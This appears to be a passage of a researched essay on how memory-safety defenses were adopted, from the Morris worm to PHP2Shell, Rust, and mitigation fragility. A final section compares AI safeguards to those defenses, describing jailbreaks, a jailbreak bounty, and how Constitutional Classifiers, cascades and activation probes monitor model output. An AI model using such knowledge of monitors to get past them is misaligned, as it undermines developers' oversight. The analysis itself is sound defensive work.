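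A C program sometimes has no exact behavior for a translation to preserve. DARPA's TRACTOR program aims to translate C into Rust that is correct, fast and natural to read. *Ghosts in the Silicon* (2026) reproduces an example from a talk by TRACTOR's manager. A C program copies a password into an 8-byte buffer, compares it with the 8-character text `s3cr8tpw`, and sets a `success` variable if they match. A longer input can overflow the buffer and overwrite `success`. The Rust translation drops the buffer and compares the texts directly.

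This is obviously what the programmer wanted. But the correct password also overflows the buffer, because C adds a zero byte at the end, and the original program works only because that byte happens to do no harm. The translator therefore has to guess the programmer's intention even for valid input. The guess is easy in a 20-line program, but in a large one, other code may depend on such an accident.

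Rust doesn't prevent mistakes in a program's logic. The Rust consultancy corrode discusses an audit of standard Unix tools rewritten in Rust, in which the largest group of bugs came from checking a file path and then using it in a separate step. Between the two steps, an attacker could replace part of the path with a link to another file. Ubuntu 26.04 kept the old versions of the copy, move and delete commands because of this kind of bug.

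AI can also be used to verify old code without rewriting it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs apply to the program that actually runs and don't risk changing its behavior, but they cover only the properties that someone thought to state.

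### Memory errors in Rust's standard library

In November 2026 Microsoft's FORGE Lab reported several memory errors in Rust's own standard library, which it had found with an AI system. Some of them allowed a program with no unsafe code of its own to corrupt memory. Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, traced them to three kinds of misplaced trust in the library's unsafe code:

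- It relied on other code not to panic, which is Rust's term for stopping after an error. A panic halfway through an operation can leave an object in a state where the program frees it twice.
- It relied on code supplied by the library's users to behave correctly, for example to report a length accurately.
- It relied on the operating system to behave as expected.

Such flaws are especially harmful in the standard library because almost every Rust program uses it. They are also more likely there, since the library contains a lot of unsafe code so that other programs need less. Developers can fix each flaw once, in the library, and programs get the fix when someone rebuilds them. Bae concluded that Rust's high standard was hard to meet but worth keeping.

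Comparing the number of these bugs with C's would be misleading. *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++* (Kobzol, 2026) points out that the two communities treat potential memory errors differently. In Rust, a library has a flaw if any safe code could misuse it to corrupt memory, even if no real program does. By that standard, C's `strcpy` would itself be a vulnerability, but C programmers blame whichever program passes it text that is too long.

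The Rust compiler's safety checks have gaps too. In October someone reported an 11-year-old flaw that lets safe code read freed memory. *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026) cites the Rust project's view that exploiting it takes deliberately malicious code. In December Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) described a search for errors that don't make a program crash. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the search found several dozen problems in Rust's type safety, including one that lets a five-line program read freed memory. About 178 similar issues were already open.

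These gaps barely weaken the case for Rust in Android, where programmers are trying to write correct code and would rarely write such a combination by accident. They matter more to anyone who compiles and runs Rust code from strangers, because an attacker can write one deliberately. Such code needs a sandbox even if it compiles.

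## Whether major attacks brought defenses into use, 1988 to 2026

Google moved Android toward Rust after years of counting vulnerabilities, not after one famous attack, although people in the security industry often claim that companies adopt defenses only after a disaster. An attack can prompt someone to start work on a defense, or to finish or turn on an existing one. Dates help to tell these cases apart, but they can't prove that an attack caused anything, so what the people involved wrote about their reasons also matters.

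### The Morris worm and `gets`

On November 2, 1988, a program written by Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, began copying itself across the internet. It guessed passwords and used a debugging command that many sites had left enabled in their mail software. It also overflowed a buffer in `fingerd`, a service that gives out information about a computer's users. *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) traced the overflow to `gets`, a C library function that copies input without checking the size of the buffer.

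The press reported that the worm had infected 6,000 computers. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a study by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, traced this figure to an estimate that 10% of MIT's machines were infected, a rate someone then applied to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher thought the number was more likely 1,000 to 3,000 and put the losses between $100,000 and $10 million. Two government laboratories alone reported losses of $172,500, so $100,000 is too low. The worm destroyed no files, and most of the cost was staff time.

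The clearest result was the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), which DARPA founded in mid-November to coordinate the response to such attacks. Programmers at Berkeley published patches within about a day, but several vendors reportedly still had none more than a month later. One vendor told GAO that a single fix required about 12 different patches for its various machines, and that sending a patch to thousands of users could cost millions of dollars.

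Spafford proposed replacing `gets` and similar functions with versions that check a buffer's size. He noted that experienced C programmers knew `gets` was dangerous and used it anyway, and that the coming C standard would include it. The function stayed in the standard until the 2011 version, C11, according to the programming reference site cppreference. Spafford also wanted each network service to run under its own account, so that an attacker who took over one could not control the rest. OpenSSH applied a stricter form of this idea 14 years after his proposal.

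Stack canaries came too late to be a direct response to the Morris worm. Cowan and colleagues announced StackGuard in December 1997, nine years after the worm. In the announcement, they credited the worm with making buffer overflows notorious, but they described a problem that was still producing new attacks. The instructions for exploiting overflows that *Phrack* published in 1996 are a more likely trigger, because they led to a surge of attacks shortly before StackGuard appeared.

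### The Windows worms and the Gates memo

In July 2001 the Code Red worm used a buffer overflow in Microsoft's web server to infect more than 300,000 machines. The Nimda worm followed in September. On January 15, 2002, Bill Gates sent Microsoft's employees a memo on what he called trustworthy computing. He told them to choose security over new features when the two conflicted, and listed the previous year's viruses and the September 11 attacks among his reasons. Microsoft then stopped most work on new Windows features for about two months while thousands of developers took security training and searched their code for flaws.

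Few other cases have such direct evidence of a link, since the person with authority over the product named the attacks himself. But some of the work had begun earlier. Microsoft's /GS canaries were public by February 2002, and a company can't design, test and release a compiler feature in a few weeks.

Worms kept spreading after the memo. In January 2003 Slammer infected most of the vulnerable database servers on the internet within about ten minutes, and its traffic put thousands of cash machines out of service. That August, Blaster spread to ordinary PCs through a Windows service that accepted network connections by default. Microsoft had released fixes before each of the four worms appeared, six months before in Slammer's case, but many customers hadn't installed them. GAO had described the same problem in its study of the Morris worm. In late 1988 intruders used a known flaw to enter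 a computer that an organization's staff had not patched, although they had patched many others.

After Blaster, Microsoft moved developers from the next version of Windows to Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, which it released in August 2004. The service pack introduced DEP, but most PCs of the time lacked the processor feature that DEP needed, so the firewall probably protected more people at first. Windows XP had included a firewall since 2001, but users had to turn it on themselves. Microsoft controlled the setting and used Service Pack 2 to turn the firewall on for everyone, which blocked the kind of unsolicited connection that Blaster used.

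It is less certain that worms led Microsoft to support DEP. The processor feature DEP needed had only just appeared, so Microsoft might have supported it around then anyway.

### Heartbleed and Spectre

In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. A client could send a server a short message and claim it was up to 64 KB long. The server sent back that many bytes, which included whatever lay next to the message in memory, such as passwords or private keys. Canaries, DEP and ASLR didn't help, because the attacker only read memory and never took control of the program. Around half a million websites were vulnerable, and many had to replace their keys.

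OpenSSL had one full-time developer when Heartbleed was disclosed. Within weeks, the Linux Foundation and several large companies created the Core Infrastructure Initiative to pay for work on neglected projects. The same fund offered money to the Kernel Self Protection Project in 2015, so money raised in response to a flaw in an encryption library helped pay for defenses in the Linux kernel. Google later named Heartbleed as its reason for creating OSS-Fuzz, which offered fuzzing to projects that could not afford it. OSS-Fuzz started 32 months after the disclosure, when fuzzing was 26 years old and Google already used it continuously on Chrome.

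Spectre, disclosed in January 2018, led to a faster response, although nobody had reported an attack on real users. A modern processor saves time by predicting what a program will do next and doing some of that work in advance. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache. A malicious script can measure these traces to infer data from elsewhere in its process.

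Google and Mozilla, which develop the two main independent browser engines, adopted site isolation at different speeds after Spectre was disclosed. Google had been working on it for years and had offered it to companies as an option in December 2017. It turned the feature on for desktop users about half a year after the disclosure. Mozilla began its version in April 2018 and finished in December 2021. Both companies faced the same threat and chose the same defense, so most of the three-year difference probably reflects how much each had already built. Google also had some advance notice, because its researchers had discovered Spectre in 2017.

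### Spyware against phones

Companies such as NSO Group sell governments software that takes over phones. In August 2016 researchers obtained a working iPhone attack after someone sent it to Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates. In July 2021 a group of news organizations reported that NSO's customers had selected journalists and politicians as possible targets. Spyware reaches far fewer people than the worms did, but its victims are often prominent, and phone makers advertise privacy.

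Apple says spyware was the main reason it built Memory Integrity Enforcement, its version of memory tagging. Apple also says the work took five years, which would mean it began around 2020, a year before the 2021 reports and soon after Arm published its tagging design. Apple was responding to repeated attacks, and no single one fits as the starting point. It could test its design against the attacks it had caught.

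Google faced the same spyware makers but left tagging optional, so the threat alone can't explain Apple's choice.

### PHP2Shell

PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites, protects its programmers from most memory errors, but the software that runs PHP programs is written in C. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes two flaws in that software, together known as PHP2Shell, which PHP's developers released fixes for on October 21, 2026. In the first, if a request reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave some internal data half prepared and later treat it as valid. The other was a use-after-free, in which a fatal error left PHP with pointers to memory from an earlier request. An attacker could use either flaw to run code on some servers without logging in.

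A developer had noticed signs of the first flaw in 2024, while fixing a problem found in PHP's first external security audit in years. The security team drafted several repairs, but each one broke existing code, created a new way to crash servers or required changes to many third-party extensions. Nobody knew of a practical attack, and the team made decisions by consensus. The work repeatedly stalled, and the PHP Foundation called the delay "a structural failure."

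The team's priorities changed on August 11, 2026, when the security company Calif showed that an attacker could exploit the flaw, and OpenAI reported the same underlying problem independently. The fix was ready 71 days later. The public emergency came near the end of this period:

- On October 17 someone made the first known attempts to exploit the flaws, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*.
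- On October 20 the flaws' catalog numbers began to circulate online, with an exaggerated severity score. Calif then published a video of its attack by mistake.
- On October 21 the developers released the fixes, a day earlier than planned, as Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, reported.

The leak therefore hastened the release by one day. The exploit that Calif had reported privately in August had a much larger effect.

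Some websites shut down temporarily as a precaution. One PHP developer quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) said that installing the update was the only real protection, so administrators had no existing defense they could turn on instead. By the end of October there had been no wave of mass break-ins, though many servers were still unpatched. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, attributed this to the confidential early warning that large hosting companies received and to the difficulty of exploiting the flaws. In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the industry had overreacted. The absence of a disaster doesn't answer the question, because the fixes and shutdowns may have prevented one.

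It is too early to know what lasting defenses will follow. The PHP Foundation had created a new security team in May and hired someone for hardening work in September, so the October emergency did not start that effort. The security team has begun to allow majority decisions, which addresses the cause of the delay more directly than another patch would. In November PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws, one of them caused by an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). The foundation remains short of money, and Reuters' *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026) describes a position much like OpenSSL's before Heartbleed.

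### Four dates for each case

The table lists when each defense was published, when the incident happened, when a product first included the defense, and when it was on by default.

| Incident and defense | Published | Incident | Shipped | On by default | Effect of the incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, stack canaries | 1997 | 1988 | 2002 (Microsoft), 2006 (GCC) | 2002 (OpenBSD) | Little sign of one |
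| Windows worms, firewall in Windows XP | Late 1980s | 2001 to 2003 | 2001 | 2004 | Hastened the default |
| Windows worms, DEP in Windows | 2000 (PaX) | 2001 to 2003 | 2004 | 2004, for the main parts of Windows | Probably hastened it |
| Heartbleed, continuous fuzzing of open-source projects | 1990 (fuzzing) | 2014 | 2016 | From 2016, one project at a time | Started the service, but not the method |
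| Spectre, site isolation in Chrome | 2006 (Tahoma) | 2018 | 2017 | 2018 | Hastened the default |
| Spectre, site isolation in Firefox | 2006 (Tahoma) | 2018 | 2021 | 2021 | Probably started the project |
| Phone spyware, memory tagging | 2019 | 2016 onward | 2023 (Pixel) | 2025 (iPhone 17) | A lasting motive for Apple |
| PHP2Shell, repair of PHP's memory handling | Private drafts after 2024 | October 2026 | October 2026 | October 2026 | Hastened it by a day |

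Defenses became defaults soonest after an incident when they were nearly finished, did not slow programs much, and were controlled by one organization that could turn them on. The Windows XP firewall and site isolation in Chrome both met these conditions. After the Morris worm, by contrast, there was no practical protection for C programs to turn on, and dozens of vendors and universities ran the affected machines.

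Apple is a partial exception, because memory tagging was far from finished when the spyware attacks began. But Apple had the money for five years of development and kept seeing new attacks during that time. A single attack might not have kept Apple working on it for so long.

### Defenses that spread without an incident

Many defenses became defaults without an obvious trigger. Privilege separation in OpenSSH began as a side project. OpenBSD turned on canaries because its leader wanted protection that was always active. Linux distributions made position-independent programs the default after 64-bit processors removed most of the overhead. Chrome had a sandbox from its first release, and its designers cited the general record of browser flaws rather than a particular attack.

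The strongest defenses also remained largely unused after serious incidents. Code Red, Slammer and Blaster all exploited buffer overflows, but Windows remained mostly C and C++. Heartbleed was caused by a missing length check, an error that bounds checking prevents, yet OpenSSL is still written in C. Microsoft and the OpenSSL project adopted measures that left the existing code in place.

The claim that major attacks bring defenses into use looks stronger than it is because people usually start with a successful defense and search for an earlier attack that might explain it. Suppose major attacks happen at random, once every two years on average, and a defense counts as a response if it ships within three years after one. The chance that at least one attack occurred in the three years before a defense shipped is `1 − e^(−1.5)`, or 78%, so most defenses would count as responses even if attacks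 had no effect.

The table has a similar bias, since it begins with well-known incidents and pairs each with a defense that eventually arrived. A fairer test would first list every large incident, including those that nobody now connects with a defense. It would then compare how quickly defenses became defaults in the years after an incident and in other years. Comparing Chrome and Firefox avoids part of this problem because the incident was the same for both.

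## Cost, compatibility and robustness as predictors of adoption

Attacks mostly hastened the adoption of defenses that were already nearly finished and that didn't slow programs much, so a defense's own properties must partly explain whether industry adopted it. In 2013, Szekeres and colleagues listed the properties they thought mattered. We can test their list against the many decisions industry has made since then.

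### The 2013 criteria

Szekeres and colleagues judged each defense on protection, cost and compatibility, which they broke down further:

- Strength of protection is the range of attacks a defense stops and how often it misses one.
- False positives were unacceptable to them in production, because each one can crash a program that was working correctly.
- Overhead meant mainly running time. They thought extra memory was a much smaller problem for most programs.
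- Source compatibility was a strict requirement, because they considered even small manual changes to existing code too costly.
- Binary compatibility lets developers protect a program in stages, because the protected parts still work with old libraries.
- Modularity means that developers can protect each library separately, without analyzing it together with every program that uses it.

The table gives the core of the comparison, including two methods not yet described. Data space randomization encrypts variables in memory, using a different key for each group. Before a program reads a value, data-flow integrity checks that the last instruction to write it was one the source code allows.

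| Defense | Overhead, average / highest | In use in 2013? | Compatibility problem | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBound with CETS | 116% / 300% | No | Old libraries | None listed |
| SoftBound | 67% / 150% | No | Old libraries | Use-after-free |
| Baggy Bounds | 60% / 127% | No | None | Use-after-free, overflows inside an object |
| Write Integrity Testing | 10% / 25% | No | Old libraries, modularity | Use-after-free, overflows inside an object, corrupted reads |
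| Data space randomization | 15% / 30% | No | Old libraries, modularity | Information leaks |
| Data-flow integrity | 104% / 155% | No | Old libraries, modularity | Imprecise analysis of the program |
| DEP | 0% / 0% | Yes | Programs that generate code | Code reuse |
| ASLR for libraries | 0% / 0% | Yes | Code must be movable | Information leaks |
| ASLR for the main program too, 32-bit | 10% / 26% | No | Code must be movable | Information leaks |
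| Stack canaries | 0% / 5% | Yes | None | Writing directly to the return address |
| Shadow stack | 5% / 12% | No | Error handling that skips returns | Changing a function pointer |
| CFI (2005) | 16% / 45% | No | Old libraries, modularity | Weak checks on returns |
| CFI with shadow stack | 21% / 56% | No | Old libraries, modularity | Imprecise analysis of the program |

According to the survey, defenses with more than 10% overhead rarely gained wide adoption. The table supports a lower limit, because every defense in use had an average overhead of about zero, and the fastest unused one, the shadow stack, had 5%. Any limit between these two figures separates the used defenses from the unused ones.

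The 5% limit that some people in industry preferred appeared in the rules of the BlueHat Prize, a contest that Microsoft (2011) announced to find defenses that would block whole classes of attacks. According to Dark Reading's *New BlueHat Prize contest focused on new ways to defend*, the judges based 30% of the score on practicality, 30% on robustness (how hard a defense is to bypass) and 40% on impact.

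Compatibility also affected adoption, separately from speed. Szekeres and colleagues blamed poor compatibility for the failure of Write Integrity Testing and the 2005 version of CFI, whose overhead they considered fairly low. PointGuard, which Cowan and colleagues presented in 2003, five years after StackGuard, encrypts pointers in memory and decrypts them just before use. Szekeres and colleagues attributed its failure mainly to its incompatibility with both existing source code and existing libraries. StackGuard's canaries, which did not have this problem, did spread.

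Robustness did not predict adoption. The survey ranked canaries among the weakest protections, yet they were in use everywhere. Microsoft's later bug bounty rules show that it kept DEP and ASLR although it knew their main weaknesses. The *Mitigation Bypass and Bounty for Defense Terms* (2018) offered researchers up to $100,000 for a new way around the defenses in Windows, but excluded code reuse as a way around DEP and individual information leaks as a way around ASLR. Microsoft also excluded one kind of Control Flow Guard bypass after another before removing that defense from the program, yet almost all of Windows still uses Control Flow Guard.

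### Ten decisions after 2013

The next table tests two versions of the rule on later decisions. The overhead rule predicts that a defense will become a default if it slows programs by at most 10% on average. Under the full rule, the defense must also need few or no edits to existing source code, work with unprotected libraries and raise few false alarms. The full rule is slightly looser than the 2013 criteria because it allows a few edits, while those criteria allowed none. The overheads come from the sources in earlier sections.

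| Defense and product | Overhead | Code changes | False alarms | Who controls the default | Outcome | Overhead rule | Full rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position-independent programs, 64-bit | Small | None, only recompiling | Not a known problem | Makers of each operating system | Default, 2013 to 2017 | Right | Right |
| Type-based CFI, Chrome on Linux | Under 1% | Some | Possible in old code | Google | Default, 2016 | Right | Wrong |
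| Type-based CFI, programs in Linux distributions | Under 1% in Chrome | Some | Possible in old code | Each distribution | Rare | Wrong | Right |
| Intel MPX | 47% with Intel's compiler | Small, in some programs | Frequent | Makers of compilers and operating systems | Dropped | Right | Right |
| Site isolation, Chrome | Up to 2.25% in page loading | About 450,000 lines | Few | Google | Default, 2018 | Right | Wrong |
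| Memory tagging, Pixel 8, synchronous | 14 to 56% | Few | Few | Google | Optional | Right | Right |
| Memory tagging, AmpereOne | 3 to 10% | Few | Few | Server operators and software makers | Optional | Wrong | Wrong |
| Memory tagging, iPhone 17 | 2% on the related M5 | Few | Few | Apple | Default, 2025 | Right | Right |
| Rust for new low-level Android code | About the same speed as C++ | New code in a new language | Only when compiling | Google | About half of new code by 2025 | Right | Wrong |
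| Fil-C | Up to 300% | Few or none | Little data | Each developer | Not a default | Right | Right |

The overhead rule is right in eight cases and the full rule in six, so adding compatibility made the predictions worse. The full rule was wrong about Chrome's CFI, site isolation and Rust because it predicts that nobody will adopt a defense that requires more than a few changes to source code, but Google owned the code and could pay its own engineers to change it. CFI is the clearest example, since this kind of defense became a default in Chrome but remained rare in Linux distributions, which package thousands of programs that other people write.

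Low overhead alone was not enough to get a defense turned on by default. Ampere's memory tagging met every criterion, but Ampere sells processors and can't turn tagging on in its customers' software.

Under an amended rule, adoption would require low overhead and someone who can both change the default and repair whatever breaks. This rule fits all ten cases, but only because it was based on them. Testing it would require applying it to defenses whose outcome is still unknown, such as ChkTag, the memory tagging that Intel and AMD plan.

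Even the overhead rule's eight correct predictions are weak evidence. Half of the ten defenses became defaults or came close, and coin tosses would get at least eight right about 5% of the time. The cases are also not independent, because three concern memory tagging and four concern Google. Choosing other cases or scoring these differently would change the count. For example, Google could have used the Pixel's faster asynchronous mode, which has an overhead of 8 to 18%, and the overhead rule gives no clear prediction in that range.

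The 2013 table has similar weaknesses. Szekeres and colleagues already knew which defenses had succeeded when they proposed their limit. They also relied on overheads reported by the tools' developers, who have reason to choose tests that make their tools look fast. According to the survey, some developers reported good results for servers with tools that were far slower on demanding calculations.

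### How overhead changes with investment

Both rules treat a defense's overhead as fixed, but it often falls when someone works on reducing it. In 2013 one reader told Regehr that a bounds-checked version of the C++ library was too slow even for finding bugs, though another said they would gladly use a Firefox half as fast if it were much more secure. The hardened C++ library that Google later used had almost no effect on speed.

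A defense can have low overhead because a company decided to adopt it. Apple designed its chips for memory tagging because it intended to turn tagging on. A defense that nobody plans to adopt stays slow, and its slowness then seems to be the reason nobody adopted it.

In their survey, Szekeres and colleagues also called it unrealistic to add new hardware features or to rewrite vulnerable programs in safer languages. Apple, Intel and Arm have since added several such features to their processors, and Google has avoided most of the rewriting by using Rust for new code.

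### Licenses and upkeep

No defense in this history clearly failed because of a patent, but legal terms caused delays. StackGuard's developers had not finished assigning their copyright when they offered their code to GCC. Microsoft settled the legal terms for the BlueHat Prize in advance. According to Dark Reading, winners kept ownership of their inventions and licensed them to Microsoft, and the other entrants kept all their rights.

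Upkeep mattered more often, as it did for canaries in GCC and PaX features in Linux. Szekeres and colleagues recommended building research tools into the GCC and LLVM compilers, even if the tools were slow at first, so that interested users could help improve them. LLVM's CFI and AddressSanitizer were both developed this way, and Google's engineers did much of the work. But inclusion in a major compiler doesn't guarantee upkeep, as GCC included MPX and later removed it.

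### Buyers and government standards

Customers can see that a phone is slow but not whether its software has memory errors. *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, points out that the organization that pays for protection is often not the one that suffers if it fails. Outside evaluation is supposed to help with both problems by showing buyers what they are getting and giving sellers a reason to improve it.

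The US government tried this on a large scale. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, traces the effort to the late 1960s, when the military wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. In 1983 the Department of Defense published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, which graded commercial products. Above the failing grade D, the main steps were:

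- C2 required controls on which users could open which files, and a record of what they did.
- B1 added labels such as "secret", which the system enforced even against a file's owner.
- A1, the highest grade, required a mathematically verified design.

The government expected companies to start at C2 and move up to higher ratings, but few did. Lipner's yearly figures add up to 76 evaluations from 1984 to 1998, some for new versions of the same product.

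| Grade | Evaluations completed |
|---|---|
| C1 | 1 |
| C2 | 32 |
| B1 | 28 |
| B2 | 6 |
| B3 | 5 |
| A1 | 4 |

A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Evaluations rose to a peak of 17 in 1994. Government demand was therefore enough to get companies to submit their ordinary products for a modest grade like C2, but not to create a market for the highest grades. Digital Equipment, a major computer maker, canceled its high-security system in 1990 because it had too few buyers. Lipner concluded that the government was too small a customer to change how companies built their products.

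The process also took effort without making products safer. Evaluators demanded extensive design documents, and some companies hired contractors to write them purely for the evaluation. The rating could be nearly meaningless in practice. Schneier (2001) noted in *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World* that Windows NT's C2 rating applied only to a machine with no network connection and no removable disks. By the late 1990s, researchers were finding flaws in evaluated products as easily as in unevaluated ones. In 2014 the US evaluation program said that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost.

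Lipner helped review the Orange Book and later led Microsoft's secure development program, so he knew the process from both sides. But he also had a professional interest in the view that companies should manage security themselves. Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, reaches a similar conclusion from a policy perspective. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, he writes that standards and testing are still the closest thing to an answer, but "at best a partial success".

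The Orange Book tested mainly for access controls and documentation, while the memory-safety standard that Watson and colleagues want would specify a property that directly rules out a class of attacks. The Orange Book's failure therefore doesn't show that their standard would fail. But the market could again be too small if only governments asked for the standard. Apple's requirement that Mac App Store programs use a sandbox worked much better, because Apple controlled access to customers that developers wanted to reach.

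### Whether mitigations delayed memory safety

Some programmers think industry would have fixed the underlying problem sooner without canaries, DEP and ASLR. One of Regehr's readers argued that increasingly clever tools for C divert resources from long-term solutions and are "prolonging our own suffering." Each mitigation stops some attacks, so managers feel less pressure to pay for a safer language. Memory errors' share of Microsoft's vulnerabilities hardly changed while the company kept adding mitigations.

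The counterargument is that mitigations delayed attackers, and Erlingsson proposed combining several of them for the same reason. For most of this period there was also no finished alternative, since enforcing full memory safety in existing C code made programs too slow and Rust was not ready until 2015.

If mitigations had caused the delay, systems that adopted them late should have moved to safer languages early. Linux adopted weaker mitigations than OpenBSD and did so later, but its kernel was still almost entirely C in 2015. This is only one comparison, and both projects lacked alternatives. The objection is stronger after 2015, when companies had alternatives. Even then, Google used both mitigations and safer languages, and Rebert lists low-overhead bounds checks among the forces that could speed up the move to memory safety.

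### Defenses that depend on each other

Mitigations have another weakness that the 2013 criteria don't capture. *On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations* (Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert, 2026) calls a defense fragile if it fails when an assumption about its surroundings no longer holds. The paper maps memory attacks to find such failures. Each point on the map is something an attacker can do, such as write to any address, and each link is a step from one ability to another.

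The analysis marks which links each of 40 defenses blocks and which ones its designers assume something else blocks. A program then searches for any remaining path from a memory error to an attacker's goal. If an assumption stops being true, the corresponding links are unblocked and the search is run again.

One such assumption is that attackers can't change a program's code. Ordinary processors have enforced this for two decades, but current graphics processors don't. When Jacobs and colleagues removed this protection from the model, every defense against control-flow hijacking failed, including CFI, because an attacker who can overwrite a program's instructions doesn't need to redirect the program to other ones. Defenses that enforce memory safety still worked, because they stop the faulty write.

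Another failure occurs when developers add Rust to a C program protected by CFI. Either defense prevents hijacking on its own, but together they leave a gap:

1. A memory error in the C code lets an attacker change a function pointer. CFI allows this, because it checks a pointer only when the C code calls it.
2. The C code passes the pointer to the Rust code.
3. The Rust code calls the function without a check, because Rust assumes that every pointer it receives is valid.

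Jacobs and colleagues used their model to look for defenses against this attack, which other researchers had already demonstrated. They found 55 minimal combinations of memory-safety tools that fully protect C code on its own, but only 4 of these also work safely alongside Rust. Those 4 prevent pointers from becoming invalid, while the others allow invalid pointers and check them on use. All 4 include Low-Fat Pointers, which often reported errors in correct programs when Jung, Ritter and Hack tested it. The combinations that are safest in the model may therefore be hard to use in practice.

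The model shows which attacks are possible in principle but not how often they succeed. Jacobs and colleagues mapped the defenses by hand and assumed that an attacker's abilities carry over freely between the C and Rust parts. They also left out failures caused by imprecise checks, such as overflows inside an object, so a defense that passes may still have gaps.

The results matter most for companies that add Rust gradually, as Google does in Android. New Rust code contains far fewer memory errors, but it can give an attacker a way around the CFI that protects the remaining C and C++. Rust's developers have acknowledged that Rust code therefore needs its own CFI checks.

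## AI safety methods that resemble cheap mitigations and those that resemble redesign

AI developers also have to choose between safeguards they can add to a finished system and designs that would rule out a whole class of failures. The properties that mattered in computer security have rough equivalents in AI:

- Overhead becomes the extra computation a safeguard needs, as a percentage of what the model already uses.
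- A false positive becomes a needless refusal, in which the system turns down a harmless request.
- Compatibility becomes whether the model, and the product built on it, can stay as they are.

Software defenses with an overhead above about 10% rarely became defaults, but this limit may be too strict for AI. A slower browser makes every user wait, but an AI safeguard can often run alongside the model. The developer then pays for more computing power, while users notice little delay.

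### Constitutional Classifiers

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but some prompts, called jailbreaks, get past this training. In an Anthropic test with questions about chemical weapons, a model with only this training resisted 14% of jailbreak attempts. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, added smaller language models, called classifiers, that check the main model's input and output:

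1. Developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is not.
2. A language model uses the list to generate harmful and harmless conversations, and further steps translate and rephrase them.
3. The developers train one classifier to recognize harmful requests and another to recognize harmful answers.
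4. While the main model writes, the output classifier updates its score after every token, which is a word or part of a word. If the score passes a limit, the system stops the answer.

The main model doesn't change, so the method has the equivalent of source compatibility.

Anthropic tested a prototype defense by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most of the dangerous questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so it could not have become a product.

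Sharma and colleagues then listed more permitted subjects, adjusted the limits and built the classifiers from a smaller model. In automated tests, the new version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts. It needed 23.7% more computation and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which is only about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations. The people who attacked the prototype did not test this version, so the strongest evidence of security is still for the prototype, which needed more computation and refused more often.

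### The two-stage cascade

An overhead of 23.7% would have kept most software defenses from being adopted. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that this overhead had made the previous system less practical to deploy. The first change was to replace its two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless on its own. This halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities but needed 50% more computation than the previous system.

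Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a cascade that reduced the computation needed. A lightweight classifier checks everything, and a more compute-intensive one checks only what the first flags. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't by itself cause a refusal, so developers can make that stage oversensitive.

If the first stage uses `c1` compute per request, the second uses `c2`, and a fraction `f` of requests reaches the second stage, the average compute per request is `c1 + f × c2`. In the first version of the cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of requests. With `c2` set to 1, the average was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first classifier accounted for 77% of this, so the best way to save more compute was to reduce what the first stage used.

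### Activation probes

A language model turns each token into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it predicts the next token. It normally discards them afterward. An activation probe is a very small classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight learned from examples, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm.

Suppose a model had only three activations, 2, −1 and 3, and the probe's weights were 0.5, 1 and 0.4, with a constant of −1. The weighted sum plus the constant is 1 − 1 + 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, which corresponds to a probability of about 55%. A real probe does the same calculation with many thousands of activations. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate language model needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly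 21,000 times as many.

Training a probe is harder than running it, because each training example has only one label for the whole conversation. A harmful conversation may begin harmlessly, so a probe trained to label every token in it harmful would learn to flag ordinary openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not trigger an alarm.

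In the final system, a probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a second stage, which combines the probe's score, weighted at 0.55, with a separate classifier's score, weighted at 0.45. If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the combined score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. With a limit of zero, the system would let the answer continue, although the probe alone would have stopped it. Since the probe uses almost no compute, average compute falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, an eightfold reduction.

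| System | Computation (previous system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
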